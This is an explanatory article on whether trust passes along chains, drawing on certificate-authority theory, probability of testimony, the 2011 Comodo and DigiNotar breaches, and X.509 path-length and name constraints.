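# Whether trust is transitive: lessons from certificate chains, webs of trust and delegated credentials

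## What it means for trust to pass along a chain

Transitive trust is the inference from "A trusts B" and "B trusts C" to "A trusts C", where all three statements concern the same purpose. People make this inference when they hire a plumber on a neighbour's word. Computers make it far more often. Each time a web browser opens a secure page, it accepts a claim about the site's identity from an organisation the user has probably never heard of, because a second organisation vouched for the first. Security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether the inference is sound, while engineers have built much of the internet's identity checking on some version of it. Whether it is sound also matters when one AI system vouches for another.

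### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of these systems pass trust along using public-key cryptography. A person or machine generates a pair of long numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely, since nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. The owner uses the private key to produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message, but it does not identify the signer.

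A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) compares it to a paper certificate, since anyone can store it and present it when needed. The storage needs no protection, because an altered copy would fail the signature check. A certificate authority, or CA, is an organisation whose signature on certificates other people accept. The relying party is whoever acts on a claim that reached them through such intermediaries.

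Suppose Alice wants to visit her bank's website. The bank has made a key pair and shown a certificate authority (CA) that it controls the web address, and the CA has signed a certificate linking that address to the bank's public key. Alice's browser has no record of this CA, so the bank's server also sends a second certificate, in which a better-known authority vouches for the CA's key and its right to issue certificates. The browser already has the better-known authority's public key because the browser's maker included it in the software. The browser uses that key to check the CA's certificate, then uses the CA's key to check the bank's certificate. Finally, the server signs some fresh data to prove that it has the private key that matches the bank's public key.

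The stored key is the trust anchor, or root. The browser's maker chose to include it, and nothing further up the chain proves it. The CA in the middle is called an intermediate CA because its authority comes from a certificate that another CA signed. In *Trust, Authorization, Badging, and/or Identification*, Denker (2014) counted well over 100 roots that software suppliers such as Mozilla recognised, and thought there was no chance that all of them could resist intelligence agencies.

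### Doing a job and recommending someone for it

Alice's browser relies on the intermediate CA to check the bank properly and on the root to be a good judge of CAs. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes this distinction in general terms. Functional trust is trust that a party will itself do a given thing properly, and referral trust is trust in a party's judgment about which others can be relied on. In Jøsang's example, Alice asks Bob for a good mechanic, and Bob recommends Eric. Alice has referral trust in Bob, and Bob has functional trust in Eric. Alice combines these to derive functional trust in Eric, whose work she has never seen.

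A longer chain yields trust only if two conditions hold. The last link must be functional trust and every earlier link must be referral trust. The purpose at the last link must also be the same as, or narrower than, the purpose at each earlier one. Someone whom Alice trusts to recommend mechanics can recommend a person to change her wheels, but not a babysitter. If Bob knows no mechanic himself and passes on the advice of Claire, who does, the conditions still hold, and Alice's trust in Eric can be at most as strong as Claire's. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, adopts a simpler rule in *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), where referral trust is transitive within one scope and functional trust is not. PGP, a program for encrypting email, similarly distinguishes between a key that is genuine and a person who is trusted to vouch for other keys.

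The inference fails most plainly when B does the job well but judges other people badly. Off the Wall Security's *Misunderstanding Trust* (2012), a security practitioner's blog post, imagines a patient choosing between a brain surgeon who has performed more than 300 operations and one who has performed six. The patient trusts the first surgeon, and the first surgeon trusts the second, but the patient does not trust the second. The post attributes this to trust coming in degrees, but Jøsang's distinction explains it better. The first surgeon's record is evidence of her skill at operating, but very little evidence of how well she judges junior colleagues.

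Trust can also fail to carry over when the recommender's judgment is sound. In *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013), Bob honestly recommends his garage to Alice because Carol, who services his car there, does excellent work. Carol takes this care because she would like to go out with Bob, so Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol with his own car, but his experience did not show how she would treat Alice's.

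### Assumptions that A never made

Jøsang's conditions leave Alice in control, because she decides that Bob's recommendations are worth having and he tells her whom he recommends. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, were worried about systems that meet neither condition. They loosely call it "unintensional transitivity" when Bob can add to Alice's trust assumptions, meaning what she takes for granted about other parties, without her agreement and perhaps without her knowledge. They saw the great strength of public-key cryptography as its potential to localise trust, so that each party depends on a few others it has chosen. A rule that lets other parties add assumptions destroys that advantage. They argued that nobody has to accept such a rule, and that the supposed proofs of it rely on hidden, unpalatable assumptions or confuse trust with other relations that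 are transitive.

Christianson's later paper calls the same problem promiscuous transitivity. Suppose the rule holds for everyone, and Bob, whom Alice trusts, decides to trust Rob. Alice now trusts Rob too, even if she believes he is an attacker, and if Bob keeps his decision to himself she may not find out until it is too late. Christianson then applies the rule to a tree of certificate authorities, with A at the top and B and C below it. Edwina, a client of B, wants the public key of George, a client of C. Neither B nor A knows the key, but C does, so Edwina has to assume that B trusts A and that A trusts C. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of clients leaves each authority trusting all the others, upwards as well as downwards. Every client must then trust the whole tree, which Christianson calls "hopelessly risky".

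Christianson also argues that, apart from its bad consequences, the inference that trust passes along a chain is logically invalid. The 2013 paper formally defines trust as an inference rule, under which A trusts B about X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A comes to believe X. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, believes that Bob trusts Carol about X, and hears Carol say X. Christianson rejects the following argument. If Bob had heard what Alice heard, he would believe X. Alice trusts Bob to be competent, meaning that she would believe whatever she thought Bob believed, so she should believe X. Since this works for anything Carol might say, Alice trusts Carol.

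The proof must be flawed, because it never uses Bob's honesty and would go through even if Bob were a liar. Christianson locates the error with a counterexample. Carol keeps the back-up copy of a key for Bob. While Bob is offline, Carol faces a fatal loss of power and must either broadcast the key, so that Bob keeps access to it, or destroy it, so that nobody else gets it. The choice depends on Bob's security policy, which Alice has never seen. Carol asks Alice to pass Bob a message giving a string of characters as his key. The message tells Bob that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice believes she has just seen the key. Alice now holds a false belief, although Carol has done what Bob trusted her to do and Bob has said nothing to anyone. The example shows that what Carol says to Alice may differ from what she would say to Bob.

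The counterexample shows that the inference is not valid in general, though it matters less for certificates than for private messages. Christianson's repair redefines trust in terms of what B says *to A*, which leaves A free to add the assumption that B says the same thing to everybody. That assumption is easy to make about a certificate, which is a public statement worded the same for every reader. The argument about consent applies much more strongly to certificate authorities than the counterexample does. Alice can read every certificate in her bank's chain and still not know why one authority decided to vouch for the next.

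### Exposure and warrant

Many practitioners consider this irrelevant. *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide from Columbia University, states that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. It concludes that a network of trust is only as secure as its weakest link. Off the Wall Security defends the same view with the example of an airliner. The passengers trust the pilot to fly the plane, and the pilot, who wants a nap, trusts a chimpanzee to do it. The passengers would be appalled, but their lives would still depend on the chimpanzee. The same logic applies if the pilot hands over to an autopilot, although most people are more comfortable with that.

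The disagreement comes largely from two readings of "A trusts C". On the exposure reading, it means that C's failure can harm A. On the warrant reading, it means that A has good reason to believe that C will do the job properly. The passengers are exposed to the chimpanzee but have no good reason for confidence in it. The blog post comes close to making this distinction when it recommends replacing "trusts" with "relies on", which is obviously transitive. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, a philosophical treatment, also classes reliance as descriptively transitive. Christianson agrees that if Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not.

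Relying on someone else's work exposes Alice only if she cannot check the result. Christianson's example is a security compliance certificate that Bob issues based on tests that Carol ran. The tests are public, so if Alice has the skill, she can rerun them and doesn't have to take Bob's or Carol's word. A guarantee can also change what Alice is exposed to. Christianson describes a scheme called Trust*, in which the parties underwrite one another, as genuinely transitive. If Bob will cover any loss that Carol causes, Alice needs confidence only in Bob's guarantee.

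Someone auditing a system should use the exposure reading and list everybody whose failure could do harm, including people the system's owner has never heard of. The warrant reading is for deciding whether to accept a claim, which requires asking what each party in the chain knew about the next. A reader's comment under the blog post quotes American government guidelines on cloud computing that use both readings. They recommend that providers disclose their subcontractors before a customer signs, because trust is "often not transitive". Denker's position, that trust is not necessarily transitive but that "never" overstates it, is also about warrant. Software tends to merge the readings. A browser that accepts any chain ending at a stored root exposes its user to every authority in the chain, and then behaves as though the user had grounds for confidence in all of them.

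### Whose statements count as whose

Lampson and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their theory on a relation called "speaks for" instead of trust. They call anything that can make statements a principal, including people, machines and keys. Principal A speaks for principal B if, whenever A says something, we can believe that B says it too. For example, a terminal speaks for the user sitting at it, and a key speaks for its owner.

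The "speaks for" relation is transitive by definition. A ∧ B denotes two principals acting jointly, who say something only when both say it. "A speaks for B" means that A = A ∧ B. Adding B's agreement to A's changes nothing, because A's statements already carry it. If A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A = A ∧ B = A ∧ (B ∧ C) = (A ∧ B) ∧ C = A ∧ C, so A speaks for C. The proof assumes nothing about anyone's honesty or competence, so it shows whose statements count as whose but not whether any of them are true.

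New links come from a rule called handoff. If A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A, because B could otherwise have asked A to make each statement. For certificates to work under this rule, everyone has to assume that the CA's key speaks for every party it certifies. Lampson and colleagues admit that this assumption may seem too strong, but explain that it is accurate because a CA that can certify Alice's key can also certify a key of its own under Alice's name and then sign as Alice. The power to vouch for a name therefore includes the power to impersonate its owner, so the exposure reading follows from the formalism.

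Two restrictions limit the damage when trust passes along a chain. First, a principal can speak for another in some matters only, such as requests to read a file. Programs that pass authority to one another often enforce a related rule, attenuation, under which authority can shrink at each step but never grow. Second, the higher authorities in a tree do not automatically speak for everything below them, because the root would then speak for everyone. The relying party starts from a nearby authority, climbs to the lowest authority that it shares with its target, and then descends to the target. This way, Edwina depends on three authorities for George's key, however large the tree grows. She still depends on the rest of the tree for other people's keys, so Christianson's complaint still partly applies.

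### What a long chain does to a report

A chain can lose information even when every link is honest and everyone has consented. In *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), Hooper supposed that each person who repeats a report conveys 100/106 of the certainty they received, a figure he took from discounting money at 6 per cent interest. He found that only half the certainty is left after twelve people have passed the report on.

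The French mathematician Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, gave the problem its exact form. Take a yes/no question and a chain of n links, each of which hands on the answer correctly with probability p and otherwise reverses it. A report is right after the next link if it was right before and the link preserves it, or if it was wrong before and the link reverses it back. Writing y for the chance that the report is right before the link, the chance afterwards is py + (1 − p)(1 − y). Each link therefore multiplies the distance between y and one half by 2p − 1. Starting from certainty, the chance that the last report is right is

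(1 + (2p − 1)^n) / 2.

| Chance that each link is right | After 4 links | After 10 links | After 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

When a question has only two possible answers, the probability of a correct report falls towards one half as the chain grows, which is no better than a coin toss. It falls no further because a second mistake can cancel the first. When the question has a great many possible answers, as with "which key belongs to this bank?", a second error almost never restores the truth, so the chance of a correct report is about pⁿ for n links that are each correct with probability p. Ten links at 0.95 give 0.60. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) gives the example of twenty witnesses in a row, each reliable nine times in ten, with a final probability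 below one in eight. It compares the effect to looking at an object through more and more panes of glass.

The formula gives the chance that the report is right. This equals the chance that a reported "yes" is true only if yes and no were equally likely to begin with. If a claim had one chance in a hundred of being true, a "yes" arriving through four links, each with reliability 0.95, raises that chance to about one in twenty.

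The formula also assumes that the links err independently, so each is equally likely to err whatever the earlier links did and whichever answer it receives. Links that run the same faulty software break this assumption, and so does a link with a motive. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* calculates how much a motive can weaken testimony. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand. If the witness has no reason to prefer one lie to another, the announcement is 90 per cent likely to be true. If the witness has bet on 79, and would name it in one lie out of nine, the figure drops to 7.5 per cent. An attacker who has taken over a certificate authority resembles this second witness, because the attacker chooses the most useful false statement.

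*Trust transitivity in social networks* analyses a mathematical model in which trust weakens as it passes from member to member. It finds that in a large network the average trust between two members vanishes unless a large enough fraction of the links carry absolute trust (p = 1), since only those links pass trust on without loss.

Digital signatures supply such links for copying. Laplace thought that printing and monuments could slow the decay of a report but never stop it, whereas a signed statement reaches its tenth reader exactly as it left the signer. As Lampson and colleagues note, the person who receives a forwarded copy has the same assurance of its source as the person who forwarded it. Alice's browser therefore reads the root's statement about the CA and the CA's statement about the bank in the original. Jøsang advises the same for recommendations in general, so that Alice receives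 Claire's opinion of the mechanic unaltered and not Bob's summary of it. Errors of judgment remain. The root may have misjudged the CA, or the CA may have failed to check the bank, and the signature on a mistaken certificate is as valid as the signature on a correct one.

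## Comodo and DigiNotar: certificate authorities breached in 2011

In March 2011 an intruder obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft sites through a small partner of Comodo, one of the largest certificate authorities. In July an intruder obtained hundreds more from DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and in August someone used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses. The signatures were genuine in both cases, and the certificates were dangerous because browsers generally accepted a certificate for any site from any authority they trusted.

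### What a browser checks

Every browser relies on a root store, the list of trust anchors that the maker of the browser or operating system has installed. The browser follows the signatures from one of these anchors down to the site's certificate. It also checks that each CA's certificate permits the holder to issue certificates, that no certificate in the chain has expired, and that the name in the site's certificate matches the address the user wanted.

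The browser may also check whether a certificate has been revoked, meaning withdrawn before it expires. CAs publish lists of the certificates they have revoked, and many run a status server that a browser can query by a certificate's serial number. In 2011, browsers by default continued the connection if they got no answer, so an attacker who controlled a victim's network could defeat the check by blocking the query.

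None of these checks establishes whether the right authority vouched for the site. Any CA that chains to a stored root can certify any name unless its certificate limits the names it may certify, and few CAs worked under such limits in 2011. If Google bought all its certificates from one supplier, browsers would still accept a certificate for Google signed by a CA it had never dealt with. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem*, scanned the whole internet 110 times over 14 months and identified more than 1,800 entities able to issue certificates that browsers would accept.

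Alice's connection to her bank uses a chain of only three certificates, but a breach at any CA outside that chain could also produce a false certificate for her bank. Suppose 500 organisations could issue such a certificate, and each independently has one chance in a thousand of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because attackers can look for the weakest organisation, while this calculation treats breaches as random. The bank cannot reduce the risk by paying for a more careful CA, because attackers can target a less careful one.

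### Comodo and its partners

Comodo sold many of its certificates through registration authorities, partner firms that checked applicants on its behalf. These firms did not hold Comodo's signing keys. They logged in to Comodo's ordering system with a user name and password, and for some of them, the system issued certificates on their approval alone.

On 15 March 2011 an attacker took over one such account. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker already had a list of targets, created a new user name and quickly submitted nine requests. Three were for Yahoo's login page and two for Google sites. The others named Skype's and Microsoft's login pages, Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, and "global trustee", which is not a web address. Comodo's checks caught the orders almost immediately, and the company revoked all nine certificates. It knows that the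 attacker received one of them, for Yahoo, because that certificate appeared briefly on a server in Iran.

The certificate chain ran straight from Comodo's root to the site and included no certificate for the partner. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* identifies the partners as two Italian businesses, GlobalTrust and InstantSSL. Users worldwide therefore depended on the password of an Italian firm that few of them had heard of. Christianson and Harbison had warned about this kind of arrangement, in which another party adds to a user's trust assumptions without the user's knowledge.

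*Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack* (Schultze, 2011) opened a discussion on Mozilla's policy mailing list that showed how the delegation had worked. After an incident with a partner in 2008, Comodo had said it now checked for itself who controlled a domain "in the vast majority of cases". Robin Alden of Comodo told the list that just under 9 per cent of partners, including the compromised firm, could still place orders without that check. For a small number of partner accounts, Comodo had also switched off a safeguard that flagged orders for high-value names.

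Alden defended the original decision. Comodo had verified that this partner did a good job of checking domains, and the partner knew its few customers and spoke their language. Comodo had planned for lazy or dishonest partners, but it had not adequately considered one whose systems an attacker had taken over completely. It had evidence of how well the partner did its work, but little evidence about whether somebody else could do that work in the partner's name.

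The browser makers wanted more than revocation, since the attacker might block browsers' checks for revoked certificates. Mozilla added the serial numbers of the nine certificates to Firefox so that the browser would reject them, and released the update on 22 March. It did not disclose the attack until then, partly because it feared the attacker would block the update, and later called this a mistake. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), withdrawing trust from Comodo as a whole risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web.

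Mozilla could not impose a smaller sanction because Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root key, leaving no intermediate CA to block. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had counted 85,440 public certificates signed directly by the same key. Mozilla asked Comodo to use a separate intermediate for each partner, so that it could cut off one partner without harming the customers of the rest.

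Andy Steingruebl of PayPal pointed out that if partners ran those intermediates themselves, Comodo could no longer see what they issued. It had caught the nine certificates only because it could see them. Kathleen Wilson, who managed Mozilla's list of accepted authorities, replied that Comodo would have to operate the intermediates and keep full control. This would keep damage from one partner separate from the others while preserving central monitoring.

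### DigiNotar: from intrusion to interception

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued ordinary website certificates, electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for the Dutch government. On 30 August 2011, after news of a false Google certificate had spread, it hired the Dutch security firm Fox-IT to investigate. Fox-IT's first report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), appeared within a week. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller account a year later, based on disk images from 265 systems.

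The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June by exploiting outdated software, then moved into the office network and on 1 July reached the protected segment that held the CA servers. That segment had no direct link to the internet, so the intruder built tunnels through machines already compromised and used them to control the CA servers' desktops remotely. The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July but did not succeed until 10 July.

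DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but it was not working. When staff got it running again on 19 July, it immediately flagged a mismatch. The company revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, a total of 332. It believed it had contained the problem and did not tell the browser makers, although some of the certificates were for Mozilla's add-ons site.

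Fox-IT eventually found traces of 531 rogue certificates. Of these, 344 named web domains, including those of Facebook, Twitter, the CIA, Britain's foreign intelligence service and the anonymity network Tor. The other 187 had names such as "VeriSign Root CA", though none of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered could be used to issue others. The certificates DigiNotar had missed included a wildcard certificate for Google, which covered Gmail and every other service under Google's main domain.

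On 4 August, DigiNotar's status server began receiving large numbers of queries about this certificate. An attacker was redirecting Iranian users who tried to reach Google, most likely by planting false entries in the directories that translate web names into network addresses. Their browsers connected to the attacker's server, received the rogue certificate, followed its chain to DigiNotar's root and showed no warning. The attacker could then read passwords, email and the login cookies that let a browser return to an account without a password.

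The revocation check made no difference because DigiNotar had no record of the certificate, and under the standard of the time a status server answered "good" for any serial number that the CA had not revoked. DigiNotar's server returned that answer 654,313 times for the Google certificate. The queries came from 298,140 distinct IP addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. Most of the others that were sampled belonged to privacy services that relay other people's traffic. The number of victims is less certain, because many people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers sent no queries.

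The interception ended because Google's Chrome browser held its own record of which keys Google's sites should use. An Iranian user whose browser had blocked the connection asked about the warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after it had first found rogue certificates.

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a Persian phrase, supposedly meaning "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader", that also turned up after the Comodo breach. Comodo had concluded that its attacker probably worked for a state. A person claiming to be a lone Iranian hacker took credit for both attacks, and proved possession of the Google certificate by using it to sign a program. Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, thought intercepting so many Iranians' traffic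 was well beyond a single hacker's means. These accounts are compatible if the person who stole the certificates passed them to somebody with access to Iran's networks.

### Controls and audits

DigiNotar had carefully protected its CA servers against physical access. Staff had to pass two interlocking doors, a hand scanner and a PIN pad to enter the room, and issuing a certificate normally required two people. The servers were far easier to reach over the network. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to them all, and Prins reported that attackers could easily guess it by brute force. The servers that Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and the most critical ones contained hacking tools that such software would normally detect.

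The CA servers stored their logs locally, where an intruder with administrator rights could alter them. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering and concluded that a log with no suspicious entries did not prove that there had been no unauthorized activity. For 198 of the 531 rogue certificates, investigators had only a log entry, without the certificate or its serial number. The databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

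DigiNotar's signing keys were stored in separate tamper-resistant hardware, and the intruder could use a key only while it was active, which required a staff member to insert a smartcard. A paper record of when each card was in the machine could have shown that the intruder had not used some of the authorities' keys. DigiNotar had no such record and could say only that the card for one authority, which served shop payment terminals, had stayed in a vault throughout.

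PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards, ETSI TS 101 456 and TS 102 042. After the breach, the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, found that DigiNotar had violated the first standard on quite a few points and had broken Dutch law, according to a summary by SANS, a security-training organisation. Browser makers relied on such audits when they accepted an authority, so users also depended on the auditor, whose work they had no way to see or judge.

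### Removing an authority

An authority can revoke only certificates that it can identify, and DigiNotar did not know how many rogue certificates existed. The intruder might also have imitated genuine certificates. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, the CA software could possibly produce a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different key. Even certificates that DigiNotar had legitimately issued years earlier were therefore no longer reliable, since nobody could tell them from such copies.

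Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for withdrawing trust from the whole company. DigiNotar had not notified Mozilla, nobody knew the extent of the breach, and attackers were already using the certificates. Other browser makers also withdrew their trust. A reader objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner against customers who had done nothing wrong. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that no certificate authority has a right to a place in Firefox, and that keeping DigiNotar would have endangered far more people than removing it harmed.

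Deleting DigiNotar's root from Firefox would not have blocked any of its certificates that also chained to another CA's root. Such chains can exist because CAs sometimes cross-sign, meaning that one CA signs another's key. On 6 September, Mozilla (2011) therefore changed Firefox to keep DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates but mark them as distrusted, so that the browser would reject any chain that passed through them.

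The Dutch government had at first asked Mozilla to exempt Dutch government certificates, which DigiNotar issued under a separate government root. The government's computer emergency team believed the breach had not affected them, and Mozilla granted the exemption. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also controlled the server that issued them. On the night of 2 to 3 September, the interior minister withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar at an emergency press conference, and the state took over the company's operations.

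The breach affected more than websites. Dutch authorities also used these certificates for tax assessments and for DigiD, the national login for public services, and notaries and bailiffs used them for entries in the land register, as SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* explains. The minister told citizens not to log in to government sites until the certificates had been replaced, according to Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad*. IEEE Spectrum described the official advice as a return to pen and paper. Gutmann put the number of certificates that needed replacing at 58,000. The government asked browser makers to delay their measures so that computers exchanging data would not all fail at once.

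OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. SCL reports that notaries and bailiffs went to court to stop this and lost. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, three weeks after its parent company predicted that the breach would have minimal impact on that part of the business. DigiNotar's certificates for the tax administration stayed in use beyond November, with extra security measures, because the authorities judged the remaining risk small. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, calls the affair the first Dutch digital disaster and attributes it partly to weak oversight and the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage.

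### Why Comodo survived

Mozilla attributed the different outcomes to how the two CAs had responded. Comodo had detected its breach, contained it and reported it at once, whereas DigiNotar had kept silent and could not show that the problem was under control. Wilson added that punishing Comodo might be counterproductive, since saying nothing would have been much easier. A CA that expects to be removed whenever it reports a breach has good reason to hide the next one.

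Schultze replied that leniency also creates a bad incentive, because CAs may neglect their checks if they can escape the consequences by admitting failures afterwards. He noted that Comodo had known since 2008 what it needed to fix and had claimed to be fixing it. Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if carelessness and concealment must receive the same sanction. Mozilla could have reserved removal for concealment and responded to carelessness with lesser measures, such as the compulsory audits of every partner that Wilson proposed.

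The two companies also differed in size, which makes it hard to say how much their conduct mattered. Gutmann counted only about 700 public website certificates from DigiNotar, 29 of them for sites among the world's million most visited. Comodo was one of three companies that had together issued about three quarters of the certificates on the public web. Erwann Abalea, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, said that a CA needs the browsers until they accept it, but that they then come to need the CA, because a browser that rejects a popular one shows its users errors on sites that still work in rival browsers.

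This weakens the threat of removal for the CAs whose breach would do the most harm. It also favors large CAs, since customers who want to be sure their certificates will keep working have a reason to buy from a CA that browsers dare not remove. In the Dutch case, browser makers were willing to accept serious disruption, but nearly all of it fell on one country.

Google later removed trust in Symantec, another of the three large issuers, more gradually. In 2017 its Chrome team concluded that Symantec had let outside firms validate certificates without proper supervision, much the same weakness as Comodo's. Chrome's April 2018 release stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 Chrome rejected the rest from Symantec's old roots. Site owners had months to find replacements, and many got them from DigiCert, a competitor that bought Symantec's certificate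 business. Because Google spread the disruption over time, the threat of removal became credible against a very large CA.

The staged approach suits an authority that has been careless, because the certificates already in use are probably genuine. With a CA in DigiNotar's position, it would have left every false certificate working until the deadline. Sorting certificates by issue date would not have helped either, because the CA writes that date, and an intruder who controls its software may be able to backdate certificates. Public certificate logs, which came into use after 2011, provide a date that does not depend on the CA.

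## Limits written into certificates: path length and permitted names

The 2011 breaches endangered the whole web because any accepted CA could vouch for any site. X.509, the standard certificate format, already included two ways to limit that power. The signing CA can write these limits into a certificate that makes its holder a CA, and browsers enforce them. The path-length constraint caps how many further intermediate CAs may follow in the chain. Name constraints list the domains that the holder and any CA below it are allowed or forbidden to certify.

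These limits match Jøsang's conditions for passing trust along a chain. A path length of zero lets a CA vouch for websites but not for other CAs, so it conveys functional trust without referral trust. Name constraints narrow the purpose for which the trust holds.

### How a browser applies the limits

*RFC 5280* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, sets out a checking procedure whose results conforming software must reproduce. The software works down the chain from the trust anchor to the site's certificate and keeps three running values. L, the maximum path length, starts at the number of certificates in the chain, not counting the anchor. P, the set of permitted names, normally starts as all names. E, the set of excluded names, normally starts empty.

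Besides checking signatures, dates and revocation, the software rejects the chain if any name in a certificate lies outside P or inside E. Every certificate except the last has to belong to a CA, so for those it also takes these steps:

1. It replaces P with the intersection of P and the certificate's own permitted list, if there is one.
2. It replaces E with the union of E and the certificate's own excluded list.
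3. It checks a field called cA, which must be set to "true" to show that the holder may sign other certificates.
4. It checks that L is greater than zero, then reduces L by one.
5. If the certificate carries a path length smaller than L, it lowers L to that value.

Step 4 skips certificates that a CA issues to itself, for instance when it changes keys. A domain falls under a listed name if it is the same as that name or adds one or more labels to its left. In Cooper's example, www.host.example.com falls under host.example.com, but host1.example.com does not.

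Intersecting the permitted names never adds a name, taking the union of the excluded names never removes one, and the path-length limit L never rises. Because the relying party does this calculation, even a dishonest CA cannot give anyone below it more authority than it received. Some programs apply the same attenuation rule to the permissions they pass on, and PGP has a comparable limit on depth.

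### One chain, three outcomes

Suppose a root signs a certificate for a banking group's CA, with a path length of 1 and bank.example as the only permitted name. The group CA then signs a certificate for a second CA, run by the group's credit card division. That certificate permits cards.bank.example and shop.example, and excludes test.cards.bank.example. A site's certificate at the end makes the chain three certificates long.

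| Point in the check | L | Permitted names (P) | Excluded names (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | all | none |
| After the group CA's certificate | 1 | bank.example | none |
| After the card CA's certificate | 0 | cards.bank.example | test.cards.bank.example |

If the card CA certifies www.cards.bank.example, the chain passes even though L is already zero, because the site's certificate is the last one and does not need to sign anything.

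If the card CA certifies www.shop.example, the chain fails. The group CA listed shop.example as permitted, but it had no authority over that name itself, so the intersection removed it.

The third certificate makes a contractor another CA, which then certifies www.cards.bank.example. The chain now has four certificates, so L starts at 4. L still drops to 1 after the group CA and to 0 after the card CA, so the contractor's certificate fails at step 4, even though the site's name is permitted.

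### When the wrong party can sign

Step 3 is the most basic of these checks, and some early browsers left it out. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Microsoft's Internet Explorer did not check whether each certificate in a chain belonged to a CA. Anyone with an ordinary certificate for their own website could use its key to sign a certificate for a bank, and the browser would accept the chain. Apple fixed the same fault in the iPhone's software in 2011.

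The check also fails if a CA sets the field wrongly. Google's *Enhancing digital certificate security* (2013) reports that on 24 December 2012 Chrome blocked a false certificate for Google's sites. The chain led through an unknown intermediate to TurkTrust, a Turkish CA. Google blocked that intermediate the next day and alerted TurkTrust, which found that in August 2011 it had mistakenly given CA certificates to two customers.

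TurkTrust explained the mistake in *Turktrust SubCA abuse and MITM'ing*, a discussion that Schultze (2013) opened on Mozilla's policy mailing list. Its staff had created two templates for CA certificates on a test system, then accidentally copied them to the live system. On 8 August 2011 the live system used them to issue certificates to two customers who had ordered ordinary website certificates. Two days later another order failed because a template was missing. Staff fixed the fault by replacing the whole set with the correct one, but nobody looked for certificates already issued from the wrong templates. TurkTrust said that it passed an audit that November, against one of the European standards that DigiNotar had also met.

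One customer had its certificate revoked before using it. The other, EGO, which runs public transport and gas services in Ankara, put its certificate on a webmail server, where it worked normally for more than a year. A participant in the discussion tried the same thing with Microsoft's web server and found that the server and Internet Explorer accepted the certificate, but Firefox did not.

In December 2012 EGO installed a firewall that could inspect its staff's encrypted traffic by creating a false certificate for each site they visited. The firewall's own signing key triggered browser warnings, so the technicians loaded the webmail certificate and its key instead. Chrome still detected the false certificates for Google's sites, using the same built-in record of Google's keys that had exposed the DigiNotar attack. TurkTrust reported that about 96 per cent of status queries about the EGO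 certificate came from EGO's own network, which suggests that little interception happened outside that network. TurkTrust also thought that EGO had meant no harm, but others on the list suspected the technicians knew they had a CA certificate, since the firewall's menu asked for one.

Erwann Abalea pointed out that the TurkTrust CA that signed EGO's certificate had no path-length constraint. With a path length of zero, L would have dropped to 0 after that CA's certificate, and EGO's certificate would have failed at step 4. The mistake would have been harmless even though nobody at TurkTrust had noticed it. At the time, industry rules made the path length optional. Gervase Markham of Mozilla quoted proposed wording that would recommend zero for any CA that signs only end users' certificates.

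### When the limit is only in a contract

A path length would not have prevented the false certificates that Google discovered for several of its domains in March 2015. They were signed by an intermediate CA belonging to MCS Holdings, which had received that authority from CNNIC, the manager of China's .cn domain. *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015) reports CNNIC's explanation that MCS had agreed to certify only domains that it had registered. MCS then installed its signing key in an interception proxy, a device that works like EGO's firewall. A company normally has to configure each employee's computer to accept such a proxy, but with MCS's key, almost any browser would have accepted the proxy's certificates.

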